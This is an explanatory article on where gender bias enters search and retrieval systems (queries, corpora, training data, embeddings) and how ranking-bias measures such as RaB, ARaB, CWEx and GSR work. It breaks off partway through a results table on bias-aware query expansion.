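# Gender bias in retrieval systems: its sources in queries, documents, training data and embeddings, and how causal tests separate them

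## How a retrieval system ranks documents, and where gender can enter

Information retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a large collection that answer a query and ranking the best ones first. Web search engines do this, as do job boards, library catalogues and chatbots that look up documents before they answer. A retrieval system shows gender bias when its results favour one gender although gender is irrelevant to what the user needs. For some queries, gender is relevant. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, give "pregnancy" and "ovarian cancer" as queries for which documents about women should rank at the top. They argue that for "how to become CEO", replacing male with female wording in an otherwise identical document should not change the ranking.

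Researchers can measure gender bias in a ranking fairly easily, but its source is harder to find because the ranking depends on the words of the query, the available documents, the program that compares the two, and the data used to train that program.

Nearly all of this research treats gender as male or female. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) say they did so in their dataset, *Grep-BiasIR*, for a practical reason, since English has few words that mark other genders. They acknowledge that this choice may strengthen the belief that everyone fits into one of two classes.

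### One query, from start to finish

The dataset of Krieg and colleagues contains 118 search queries that don't mention gender, such as "career opportunities nurse". When a user enters this query, the system computes a relevance score for the query paired with each candidate document from its corpus, the collection of documents it searches. It then sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list.

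A large corpus may hold billions of documents, too many to score carefully. Almost all large systems therefore work in two stages (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*). A fast method scans the whole corpus and keeps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, then rescores only those. The example program in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) fetches 100 candidates and keeps the best 10 after reranking. This matters for bias because a reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives. If only three of the 100 candidates are about male nurses, at most three documents about male nurses can reach the top 10.

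The usual fast method is BM25, a ranking formula that counts the words a document shares with the query and involves no neural network. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) sets out the theory behind it. Each query word that occurs in a document adds to its score, and a word that is rare in the corpus adds more than a common one. Repeating a word raises the score by less each time. At a typical setting, in a document of average length, a word that occurs twice adds 1.375 times as much as it would if it occurred once, and no number of repetitions takes it past 2.2 times. The same count adds less in a longer document.

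For the nurse query, Grep-BiasIR includes a short text with the title "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Women". A second version has "Men" and "males" where the first has "Women" and "females", and a neutral version has "You" in the title and no gender word at all. BM25 gives the male and female versions exactly the same score. The query contains no gender word, so "women" and "men" add nothing, and the two texts are equally long. (The neutral version is two words shorter and scores very slightly higher.)

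BM25 takes no account of gender, but it can still return a gender-imbalanced list because it passes on whatever imbalance the corpus has. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, note that the query "nurse", under a word-matching formula like BM25, retrieves a disproportionate amount of female-related content. They attribute this mainly to the collection, where documents that contain "nurse" most probably also contain female-related words, and partly to how ranking models estimate relevance.

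### Encoders and embeddings

Word matching fails when a relevant document uses different words from the query, such as "hospital jobs". Neural rankers handle this with an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) called the text's embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings.

In a bi-encoder, the network processes the query and the document separately. With f for the encoder, q for the query and d for the document, the relevance score is

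s(q, d) = f(q) · f(d)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Since f(d) does not depend on the query, the system can compute all document embeddings in advance. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query and searches for the document vectors that score highest, which makes a bi-encoder fast enough for the first stage.

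To see how gender can affect such a score, suppose an embedding had just two numbers, the first high for texts about nursing careers, the second positive for female content and negative for male content. The women's version of the nursing text might get (2, 1) and the men's version (2, −1). If the encoder gives the query the vector (3, 0), both versions score 6. If it instead gives the query (3, 0.5), because "nurse" occurred near "she" so often in its training text, the women's version scores 6.5 and the men's 5.5, although the user typed no gender word. Real embeddings are much longer. Those from Alibaba's Qwen3 encoders have between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, none of them reserved for gender (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*).

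A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together, so every word of the query can interact with every word of the document. It usually ranks documents better than a bi-encoder, but it has to run the full network for each query-document pair, so it is used as a reranker. The reranker of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, puts both texts into a single prompt for a language model and derives the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes bi-encoders and cross-encoders as the two common designs for language-model rankers. Experiments that edit embeddings suit bi-encoders best, because a cross-encoder produces no separate document embedding to edit.

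### How training shapes an encoder

Engineers build an encoder in stages. In pre-training, they adjust a neural network until it can predict hidden or upcoming words across a very large amount of text. The network learns which words tend to occur together, including unintended associations. Rekabsaz and Schedl point out that pre-trained embeddings strongly associate "nurse" and "housekeeper" with "she" and "woman".

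A pre-trained model is still a poor retriever, so contrastive training follows. Each training example consists of a query, a relevant document d⁺ and some irrelevant ones, the negatives d⁻. The engineers then adjust the encoder to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log ( exp s(q, d⁺) / [ exp s(q, d⁺) + Σ exp s(q, d⁻) ] )

The loss is small when the relevant document scores well above the negatives. The formula has no term for gender, but gender information in the query vector can still lower the loss. In the earlier example with invented vectors, suppose the women's text is the relevant document and the men's text is the only negative. With the query at (3, 0), the two texts tie and the loss is 0.69. Moving the query to (3, 0.5) lowers the loss to 0.31. So if the relevant documents for nursing queries are about women more often than the negatives are, training can lower the loss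 by moving those queries toward the female side.

Rankers are traditionally trained and scored on relevance judgments, which are human labels that mark whether a document answers a query. The best-known large set is Microsoft's *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), which drew about a million real questions from the logs of the search engine Bing. Bing's retrieval software picked around ten passages per question, and human editors then wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. Any bias in Bing's ranking could therefore affect the labels, because it influenced which passages the editors saw.

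The labels are also incomplete, because the editors did not have to mark every passage that answered the query. According to *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019), a query in the development set has one marked passage on average, and an unmarked passage may well be relevant. Xu and colleagues list unlabelled passages that BM25 ranks highly as a common source of negatives, the examples of wrong answers used in training. A good passage about men in nursing that no editor marked can end up among them.

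Because labels are expensive, engineers also train without them. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studies Contriever, an encoder trained to treat two chunks of the same document as a matching pair and chunks of different documents as non-matching. Two chunks of one biography nearly always refer to a person of the same gender, so gender is plausibly a useful cue for this task. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model write about 150 million training pairs, then selected about 12 million of the better ones for a second round of training.

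Language models now assign relevance labels too. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports earlier findings that replacing human judgments with automatic ones has little effect on how competing systems rank, with rank correlations of 0.8 and higher. But *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) notes that some researchers reject fully replacing human judges. A language model's own gender associations can therefore enter a ranker's training data, replacing an annotator's or adding to them.

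### Four places, and two that lie on one path

Gender can enter through the wording of the query, the corpus, the training data (both pre-training text and relevance judgments) and the embeddings. Other papers divide the sources differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the query, the retrieval method and the judged documents. *Tutorial on Gender Fairness in Information Retrieval Systems* (Bigdeli and Arabzadeh) distinguishes relevance judgments, the structure of retrieval methods and the learned representations. Neither lists the corpus separately, which is awkward because the corpus is the main reason a word-matching formula returns so many women for "nurse".

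The searched corpus and the training data can be the same text. Rekabsaz and Schedl, for example, searched the MS MARCO passages with rankers trained on MS MARCO. The passages therefore affected both which passages could be retrieved and how the ranker scored them. Rebalancing the searched passages without retraining the ranker changes only which passages can be retrieved.

Embeddings and training data are also hard to treat as rival explanations, because training data affects the score through the embedding. An encoder places "career opportunities nurse" slightly on the female side because training put it there, so the embedding is the near cause of the biased score and the training data is a distant one. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe how embeddings that already carry bias from pre-training are trained further on judged documents, which may reinforce the bias. Xu and colleagues describe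 knowledge distillation, in which a bi-encoder learns to imitate the scores of a cross-encoder, so the cross-encoder's training data also shapes the bi-encoder. If removing gender from the embeddings makes the bias disappear, the experiment has identified the near cause but not which stage of training produced it.

### What it means to say that one part causes the bias

A causal claim about a retrieval system is a claim about what would change if someone altered one part and held the rest fixed. The idea comes from philosophical theories in which causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001). For example, if the corpus causes the results for "nurse" to skew female, the same ranker would return a more even list for the same query if the corpus had as much text about male nurses as about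 female ones.

Retrieval results alone don't show whether a gender bias comes from the encoder or the corpus. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the query "Who is a famous singer?" in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, a study of language models that retrieve documents before answering. An encoder biased towards men may favour a document about Michael Jackson while a corpus biased towards women favours one about Whitney Houston, so the retrieved document reflects both biases. They say their measure of encoder bias inherently includes the bias of the corpus. To see how the encoder affects the final answers, they tested 20 encoders with different biases while keeping the language model and corpus the same.

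The effects of causes in this sense need not add up to 100 per cent of the difference. In the invented example, the women's version scored one point higher than the men's. Setting the second number to zero in either the query or both documents removes that whole point, so the query's number and the documents' numbers are each a cause of the full difference. Holding the rest fixed is also difficult in practice, because retraining an encoder on more balanced data will move embeddings that have nothing to do with gender.

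Researchers have used these interventions to test the sources:

- They add, remove or swap gender words in the query and compare the results.
- They swap the gender words in a document, keep everything else identical, and see whether its score changes.
- They change the mix of documents in the corpus while the ranker stays as it is.
- They rebalance the training data, or swap gender words in it, and train the ranker again.
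- They apply concept erasure, which changes the embeddings so that a simple classifier can no longer predict gender from them, and rank the documents afresh.
- They patch a single component inside the encoder, copying its internal signal from a run on one version of a text into a run on another, and record how far the score moves.

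## Three measures of gender bias in search results

Studies of search systems use "gender bias" to mean three different quantities. Result skew is a surplus of male or female content in the top results for queries that mention no gender. The performance gap is the difference in retrieval quality between queries about women and queries about men. The swap difference is the difference in score between two texts that are identical except for their gender words.

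A system can show bias on one of these measures and not the others. BM25 has a swap difference of zero on the nursing text, yet its results for "nurse" skew female. An encyclopedia might have as many articles on female chemists as on male ones, but the articles on women might be shorter and leave more out. A ranker that ignored gender completely could then return a balanced list for "famous chemists" and still do worse on questions about women. An encoder that strongly prefers male wording will return only texts about women if the corpus has nothing else. So an experiment that finds the cause of bias on one measure may not help explain bias on another.

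| Measure | Queries used | What researchers compare | Fair when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result skew | Queries that mention no gender | Male and female content in the top results | The amounts are equal |
| Performance gap | Queries about women and queries about men | Quality of the results | Quality is equal |
| Swap difference | Queries that mention no gender | Scores of two versions of one text | The scores are equal |

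Seyedsalehi and colleagues connect these quantities to two ideas from the fairness literature. Group fairness means statistically comparable treatment of groups, and individual fairness means similar outcomes for similar individuals. They treat a surplus of male content as a violation of group fairness, and worse rankings for queries about women as a violation of individual fairness. Their formula for group fairness, though, requires that two documents with identical content but different genders each be equally likely to rank above the other. A swap tests this condition, but a skewed list doesn't show that a ranker violates it, because the male and female documents in a real corpus differ in much more than gender.

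### When a gendered ranking is right

Researchers measuring gender bias must first exclude queries like "pregnancy", which ought to return texts about women. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call such queries implicitly gendered because they contain no word like "she" or "woman". A program that only checks for gender words would classify them as neutral and count the correct results as biased, so the best-known query sets use human annotators to remove them.

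Human annotators can't settle every case. The query "Who was the first person on the moon?" mentions no gender, but every good answer is about Neil Armstrong. A measure that requires equal amounts of male and female content gives those answers the worst possible score. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that such measures contain an unstated value judgment that an unbiased system represents men and women equally whenever the query is neutral. That requirement is reasonable for "how to become ceo" but makes little sense for the moon landing query.

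Gender also matters for some queries that don't mention it. The dataset of Krieg and colleagues includes "healthy body fat percentage" as a neutral query. The healthy range differs between men and women, so a balanced list of results serves a user of unknown gender well. But a text that gives the range for women becomes false when its female words are replaced with male ones, and scoring the two versions differently would not obviously be an error.

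### Result skew: RaB and ARaB

The usual measures of result skew come from Rekabsaz and Schedl. They first give each document a male magnitude m(d) and a female magnitude f(d), based on a short list of male words such as "he", "man" and "him" and a similar list of female words such as "she", "woman" and "her". In the yes/no variant, m(d) is 1 if the document contains at least one male word and 0 otherwise, and f(d) is defined the same way for female words. A document with both kinds of words therefore counts as balanced, even if "he" appears twenty times and "she" once.

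Rank Bias, or RaB, is the average difference between the two magnitudes over the top t results for a query:

RaB_t = (1/t) Σ [ m(d_i) − f(d_i) ],  for i = 1 to t

Positive values mean more male content. RaB ignores the order of the results, although users look at the first few most. Average Rank Bias, or ARaB, brings the order in by computing RaB for the top result alone, then for the top two, and so on down to t, and averaging these values:

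ARaB_t = (1/t) Σ RaB_x,  for x = 1 to t

Suppose a query returns five results. Numbers 1, 2 and 4 contain male words, number 5 contains female words, and number 3 contains neither.

| Top x results | Male minus female documents | RaB_x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

RaB for the list is the last entry, 0.40. ARaB is the average of all five entries, 0.76. The first result enters every row and the fifth only one, so the first counts about eleven times as much in ARaB. If the same five documents appeared in reverse order, RaB would still be 0.40, but ARaB would be −0.07, a slight female bias. A paper that reports only one of the two measures can therefore omit important information about the ranking.

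The word-count variant replaces the yes/no magnitudes with a sum of logarithms. For each male word w on the list, it adds the logarithm of the number of times w occurs in the document:

m(d) = Σ log( count of w in d )

The logarithm keeps a document that repeats "he" fifty times from outweighing the rest. But the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a text that contains "he", "him" and "man" once each gets a male magnitude of 0, the same as a text with no male words. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the formula gives no value for absent words, and a program that computes the measure has to depart from it. The standard fix is log(1 + count), which gives absent words 0 and the text with three male words 2.08 (in natural logarithms). A text with "she" once and "he" three times scores 1.10 toward male if the program only skips absent words, but 0.69 if it adds one to every count. Scores from the word-count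 variant are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same fix.

To score a whole system, researchers average RaB or ARaB over many queries. Since the values are signed, a system that returns only men for half the queries and only women for the other half averages zero. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that the average hides this spread. They also note that the measures don't account for skew already in the corpus, and consider this harmless when comparing rankers on one corpus. They are right about that use, but the omission does matter when looking for the cause of the bias.

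### The queries behind the averages

An average also depends on which queries go into it. Rekabsaz and Schedl chose their queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing questions, in a way that favoured extreme cases. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that Rekabsaz and Schedl ran seven rankers and computed the word-count version of RaB for the top 10 results of each query. For each ranker, they then took the 500 queries most skewed toward men and the 500 most skewed toward women. Removing duplicates from these 14 lists left 3,924 queries.

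Three crowd workers then classified each query, and a majority vote decided. Queries on which all three disagreed dropped out, which left 3,750:

| Class | Queries |
|---|---|
| Non-gendered | 1,765 |
| Male | 1,202 |
| Female | 742 |
| Other or multiple genders | 41 |

Researchers measure skew on the 1,765 non-gendered queries. These are queries for which at least one of seven rankers gave unusually skewed results, not a representative sample of what people ask Bing, so the average size of the skew should be larger than for ordinary neutral queries. The direction of the skew is also hard to interpret. The method took equal numbers of entries from the female and male ends, regardless of how common each kind of skew was in the full set, and the annotators then removed more male queries than female ones. An average that leans male could mean that the male extremes went further or that more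 of them survived the filter, but it doesn't show what share of neutral searches on MS MARCO lean male.

Comparisons between rankers on these queries are safer, since all the rankers are tested on the same set. They still put the seven original rankers at a slight disadvantage, because the method picked queries on which those rankers had produced extreme results, and extreme results are partly luck. An eighth ranker tested later on the same queries may look a little less extreme for that reason alone.

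Researchers made a smaller set from the 1,765 queries by keeping those for which they judged that skewed results could reinforce inequality, in areas such as careers, health and politics. The 215 remaining queries include "how important is a governor?" and a question about when babies start eating whole foods. This selection removes many pointless cases but depends more heavily on the judgment of the two people who had to agree on each query.

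### From word lists to labels by a language model

In RaB, a text about men can cancel out a text about women. NFaiRR, another popular measure, rewards documents that are individually neutral. As Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe it, a document gets a neutrality of 1 if it has few or no gender words or equal numbers of male and female words, and 0 if all its gender words are of one gender. The measure adds up the neutrality of the top results, weighting higher ranks more, and divides the sum by the highest total that any ordering of the candidate documents could reach.

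Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, object that a list can be balanced even when single documents in it are biased. If ten results alternate between biographies of men and biographies of women, each has a neutrality of 0, and so does the list. Their measure, TExFAIR, pools the gender words of the whole list, weighted by rank, and compares the male and female shares with a target such as half each. Which measure is better depends on what one wants from a search engine. For "best football player" a mix of men and women seems fine, while for "how to ask for pay rise" one might prefer advice that addresses everybody.

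Both measures count words, and word counts can miss what a text is about. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, give the example of a medical report on a nine-year-old boy who came to a clinic with his mother. It contains "his mother" and "her sons", so the counts balance and the text passes as neutral, although the patient is male. They therefore had language models label each document as male, female or neutral, and built a new measure on the labels, Class-wise Weighted Exposure or CWEx:

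CWEx = α · E_neutral − (1 − α) · | E_male − E_female |

E stands for exposure, the share of attention that a class receives. A document at rank i has weight 1/log₂(1 + i), and the exposure of a class is the total weight of its documents divided by the total weight of the list. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much neutral documents matter compared with the balance between the genders. In the five-result example above, the exposures are 0.70 for male, 0.13 for female and 0.17 for neutral documents, so with α at 0.5 CWEx is −0.20. A fully neutral list would score 0.5. A fully male list and a fully female list would both score −0.5, because the vertical bars drop the sign, so CWEx doesn't show which gender a list favours.

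To test the labels, Mousavian and colleagues compared them with human labels on two datasets. The first contained texts that Krieg and colleagues had written with a chosen gender, so the correct labels were known. The second was new and contained 893 passages that rankers had returned for MS MARCO queries. Three crowd workers labelled each passage, and 636 passages were labelled neutral. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

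| Source of the labels | Kappa, texts by Krieg and colleagues | Kappa, MS MARCO passages |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model for that dataset | 0.858 | 0.572 |
| Word counts, as in NFaiRR | 0.270 | 0.387 |

The best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o on the first dataset and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the second. The paper's headline improvements of 58.77% and 18.51% are the differences between these kappa values multiplied by 100, not relative gains. The advantage on real passages is less secure than it looks in the table, because the Llama model beat the word counts only when the prompt included one worked example. With instructions alone, GPT-4o reached 0.333 and the Llama model 0.218, both below the word counts. The human labels are also a somewhat weak standard, because the crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately.

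Mousavian and colleagues had people check the labels of single documents, not judge whole rankings, so the agreement figures don't show that CWEx matches people's sense of which list is fairer. The choice of formula can matter at least as much as the labels. On 20 of the non-gendered queries, the ranker MiniLM came first with α at 0.5, BERT with α at 0.7, and TinyBERT on NFaiRR. The margins were below 0.005, so with only 20 queries these rankers are best treated as tied.

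### Stereotype reinforcement

A system could have no skew on average and still return women for "nurse" and men for "electrician". In 2020, Fabris, Purpura and colleagues proposed a measure of this pattern in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*. The measure tests whether queries with female associations get results with female associations, and likewise for male ones.

The measure rests on a gender score for every word, taken from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words that a program learns from large text collections. Fabris and colleagues find the direction in which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ, and score each other word by how far it points that way. "Sister" gets 0.31 and "brother" −0.22. The rest goes in four steps:

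1. Average the scores of the words in the query, leaving out function words such as "the".
2. Average the scores of the words in each result, leaving out function words and any word that is also in the query.
3. Average the results into one score for the list, with the weight 1/log₂(1 + rank).
4. Plot the list score against the query score for many queries and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the measure, called GSR.

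With g(q) for the score of a query and g(L) for the score of its list, the slope is

GSR = covariance of g(q) and g(L) / variance of g(q)

A test of GSR used a toy collection with sentences like "The man is an electrician" and "The woman is an electrician" for twenty occupations. An engine that always returned the stereotypical sentence had a slope of 1.61, one that returned both had a slope of 0, and one that always returned the unexpected sentence had a slope of −1.61. Because GSR is a slope, adding the same amount of male language to every list would raise RaB but leave GSR unchanged.

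The measure also detects stereotypes in sentences without "he" or "she". When the sentences paired jobs with adjectives, as in "The plumber is hardworking", an engine that followed the stereotypes had a slope of 0.16.

On real documents, Fabris and colleagues compare each engine's GSR with that of an imaginary perfect engine, which returns exactly the documents human assessors marked as relevant. They don't use zero as the target because a good answer to "in vitro fertilization" will contain words like "mother" and "egg", which score as female simply because of the subject. On Robust04, a collection of about 528,000 news articles with 249 queries, the slope was 0.085 for the perfect engine, 0.094 (11% higher) for BM25, and 0.16 (84% higher) for a simple ranker that compares texts by their average word embeddings.

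Fabris and colleagues repeated the measurement with embeddings learned from other text, because the ranker and the measure had used the same embeddings and the last figure could be circular. The ranker was still 62% above the perfect engine. The word scores are crude. "Child labor" ranks among the most female queries in the collection, apparently because "labor" also means giving birth.

Fairness here means adding no stereotypes beyond those in the relevant documents. Fabris and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline mixes a subject's normal vocabulary with historical bias in news coverage. A search engine that matches it may still pass on every stereotype in the articles that assessors judged relevant. The measure therefore suits an audit of rankers, but it would be a poor way to find out how much bias the corpus contributes, because comparing results with the baseline removes the corpus's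 share.

### The performance gap

To measure the performance gap, researchers score how well the system answers each query, rather than counting gender words in the results. They average the scores separately for queries about women and queries about men, then subtract one average from the other. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues subtract the average for queries about men from the average for queries about women, so a negative gap means the system answers queries about women less well.

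Two quality scores are common. MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank, uses only the position of the first relevant result. A query scores 1 if that result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if the top 10 contain nothing relevant. NDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for every relevant result in the top 10 and lowers the credit more gently with rank:

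DCG@10 = Σ rel_i / log₂(1 + i),  for i = 1 to 10

NDCG@10 = DCG@10 / DCG@10 of the best possible ordering

Here rel_i is 1 if the result at rank i is relevant and 0 if it isn't (some datasets use finer grades). If a query has one relevant document and the system ranks it second, NDCG@10 is 0.63 and the reciprocal rank is 0.5.

MRR@10 and NDCG@10 can disagree about which gender the system serves worse. Suppose there are two queries about women and two about men, each with one relevant document. The system ranks one of the women's documents first and leaves the other out of the top 10, while it ranks the men's documents second and third. MRR@10 is then 0.50 for women and 0.42 for men, but NDCG@10 is 0.50 for women and 0.57 for men. The order reverses because MRR gives less credit than NDCG for second and third place. Such reversals are less likely with hundreds of queries, but a small gap on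 one score is still weak evidence of bias.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built their test set, NQ-gender, from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. They kept queries containing "who", "whose", "whom", "person" or "name", and searched these for gender words. This caught many false positives, such as "Who starred in O Brother Where Art Thou?", where "Brother" is part of a film title. Two of the researchers then labelled each query by hand for the gender of its subject and for whether it restricts the gender of the answer. They discarded any query on which they disagreed.

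The second label is important for causal questions because only queries whose gender word restricts the answer test whether a ranker uses gender. "Who was the actress that played Bee" contains a female word, but everyone who played Bee is female, so a system could ignore the word without any loss. For "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?", a system that ignored "sister" might return a passage about the boy in the lead. About 416 of the 816 annotated queries (51%) restrict the answer in this way. The researchers report a gender split of 59% female and 41% male. They also kept queries about people with no gender word as a control, to check whether erasing gender from embeddings harms results on other queries.

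A performance gap is hard to interpret because the two groups contain different questions. A question about the first female prime minister of Finland and one about the first male prime minister have different answers in different passages. The questions about women might be harder, the articles about women might be less detailed, or the relevance judgments might omit more of the good passages for those questions. Any of these could produce a gap even if the encoder had no gender information. With perhaps two hundred queries per group, many of them scoring close to 0 or 1, a gap of a few points could also be due to chance.

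Larger query sets exist, but their labels are less reliable. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe one in which a BERT classifier, trained on the 3,750 annotated queries, labelled 51,827 more MS MARCO queries: 48,200 as neutral, 2,222 as male and 1,405 as female. The classifier was right for about 86% of the annotated queries. Roughly half of the annotated queries were gendered, but gendered queries are rare in the larger set, so neutral queries mislabelled as gendered can make up a larger share of the gendered labels. If the classifier mislabelled only 3% of the neutral queries this way, some 1,400 of the 3,627 queries labelled male or female would really be neutral. A gap measured on those 3,627 queries would then probably look smaller than it is.

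### The swap difference

The swap difference avoids the problem of unequal questions by keeping everything but the gender words the same. For a query q and a text in two versions,

swap difference = s(q, male version) − s(q, female version)

where s is the relevance score. In the invented nursing example, where the women's version scored 6.5 and the men's 5.5, it is −1. Neither the mix of the corpus nor the difficulty of the question can produce this number, since both versions face the same query and no other document plays a part (apart from the word statistics a formula like BM25 takes from the corpus). If it isn't zero, the ranker responds to the gender words, or to something that changed along with them.

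Krieg and colleagues designed Grep-BiasIR for such comparisons. Its 118 neutral queries cover seven areas where gender stereotypes are common, including careers, child care, housework and physical strength. Each query has one relevant and one non-relevant text, both in the same three versions as the nursing text, which makes 118 × 2 × 3 = 708 documents. The researchers took the relevant texts from Google results, and either took the non-relevant ones from the same results or wrote them. For "how to become ceo", the relevant text describes a study of what enables some men, women or people, depending on the version, to become CEOs. The non-relevant text is about work-life balance in the construction industry.

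The non-relevant texts allow a stricter test of whether an off-topic text of the favoured gender can outrank one that answers the query. Two postdoctoral reviewers also marked which gender they expected a stereotype to favour, and kept the mark only where they agreed. For "how to easily clean at home", they expected female. With these marks, researchers can check whether a ranker's bias follows the stereotypes or leans toward one gender throughout.

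The dataset is small, and Krieg and colleagues warn that it reflects Western stereotypes as seen by three women, one who wrote the queries and two who reviewed them. Comparisons with the neutral versions also need care. In the published example for "how to become ceo", the neutral version of the construction text lacks the last sentence of the male and female versions, so its score could differ from theirs because it is shorter. Comparing the male and female versions with each other avoids this problem.

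Even a perfect swap of gendered words can change more than gender. "What enables some women to become CEOs?" reads like an article about overcoming a barrier, but few people would write "What enables some men to become CEOs?" Because the first kind of sentence is far more common in ordinary text, an encoder trained on that text may score the second lower for its unusual wording, even if it has no general preference for women.

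The size of a swap difference is also hard to interpret on its own. Encoders produce scores on different scales, so a difference of 1 may be large for one and small for another. Its effect on users depends on how other documents score. If the next-best document in the nursing example scores 4, either version ranks first, and nobody will notice the difference. If a hundred documents score between 5.5 and 6.5, the men's version ranks a hundred places lower than the women's. Abolghasemi and colleagues therefore measure a ranker's sensitivity to gender on the ranking itself, by substituting gender words and comparing the new order of results with the original.

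## Bias that comes from queries

Queries can contribute to gender bias in three ways. Users may write a gender into a query, as in "male nurse". A query with no gender word, such as "nurse", may still be strongly associated with one gender, which can skew the results. And queries about women may be harder or easier to answer than queries about men, perhaps because they are longer, more ambiguous or about less famous people. This can create a performance gap between the two groups of queries.

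### When users mention gender

In *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023) studied when people put gender words into their queries. They started from prototype theory from psychology, which holds that people understand a category through a typical example and mention a property mainly when it departs from that example. People say "green banana" but rarely "yellow banana". Similarly, someone who pictures a nurse as a woman would type "male nurse" to find a man but only "nurse" to find a woman.

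To test this, the researchers showed people short texts from Grep-BiasIR and asked for a query that would bring each text to the top of the search results. Some texts fitted a gender stereotype, such as one on parental leave for mothers, and others went against it, such as the same text about fathers. The researchers then counted the queries that mentioned gender, including those that used words like "maternity".

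A pilot study used 15 texts and 224 participants in the US. In the main study, 400 people in the UK each wrote queries for eight texts, seeing a randomly chosen male, female or neutral version of each. Before the task, 186 of them read a text about gender bias in search engines. The main-study figures below come from the other 214, who wrote 1,097 queries for the male and female versions.

| Share of queries that mention gender | Text goes against the stereotype | Text fits the stereotype | Difference |
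|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, all texts | 81% | 62% | 19 points |
| Main study, all texts | 86% | 43% | 43 points |
| Main study, topics with a female stereotype | 87% | 52% | 35 points |
| Main study, topics with a male stereotype | 84% | 34% | 50 points |

The direction of the effect is clear, but 43 points is probably too high for search topics in general, because the researchers chose the eight texts that had shown the strongest effect in the pilot. The participants were also describing a text that already named a gender, rather than looking for something they wanted to know.

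Reading about gender bias beforehand made no overall difference to the gap. It shrank by 11 points among men, which could be chance, and grew by 13 points among women, for unclear reasons. The participants' own gender had no significant effect on the overall gap either. *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior* (Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, in a laboratory study of 64 people, that age predicted query wording more consistently than gender did.

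Search logs fit prototype theory less well. Raj, Craswell and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, examined 4.7 million cases from 2021 in which a Bing user repeated a query with an added gender word, as in "bmi calculator" followed by "bmi calculator for men". Users added words for women in 54% of cases and words for men in 46%. But the share for women was 82% after history queries and 41% after parenting queries, as the theory would predict.

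But when Raj and colleagues used word embeddings to score the gender association of each original query, the score barely predicted which gender users added, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 for every topic. People who searched for "baby doll dress", for instance, tended to add a word for women. Shopping probably explains part of the weak correlation. Users added gender words to shopping and fashion queries about 16 times as often as to queries in general, and someone buying clothes needs the right size and cut whatever the stereotype.

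Some gender words in queries come from the search engine's suggestions. Users had clicked on a suggested query in 13% of the Bing cases, and the share was 26% for psychology queries. The subjects suggested can also differ by gender. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) reports significantly more political suggestions for female German politicians than for male ones. Earlier studies found a different pattern, possibly because they collected only the first ten suggestions for each name.

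The query "male nurse" should return texts about men, so a gender word in the query does not in itself make the results biased. Bias is more likely when the query is just "nurse". If people who want texts about women type only "nurse" and then click on those texts, a ranker trained on their clicks may learn to favour women for that query. Kopeinik and colleagues propose simulations to measure how much such habits add to the bias of search engines.

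### Rewriting queries that mention no gender

Researchers can test whether a query's wording contributes to skewed results by rewriting the query while keeping the corpus and ranker fixed. *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2021) does this by modifying query expansion. Ordinary query expansion runs the query once, adds informative words from the top results, and runs the expanded query. This can add gender words that the user didn't type, such as "women" for the query "symptoms of heart attack".

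Bigdeli and colleagues inserted a step before the system picks the words. They reordered the first results by

adjusted score(d) = (1 − λ) · relevance(d) − λ · bias(d)

Here bias(d) measures how gendered document d is, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of that measure. The system then took its extra query words from the top 10 reranked documents. For the heart attack query, "women" was no longer among the added words, and words such as "stroke" and "sudden" were. Finally, BM25 ranked the whole corpus for the expanded query.

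Tests of the method used 700 queries on four standard collections of news articles and web pages. The table gives the skew in the top 10 results, measured with the word-count variant of ARaB.

| Collection | Original query | Ordinary expansion | Bias-aware expansion | Reduction from ordinary expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 30% |
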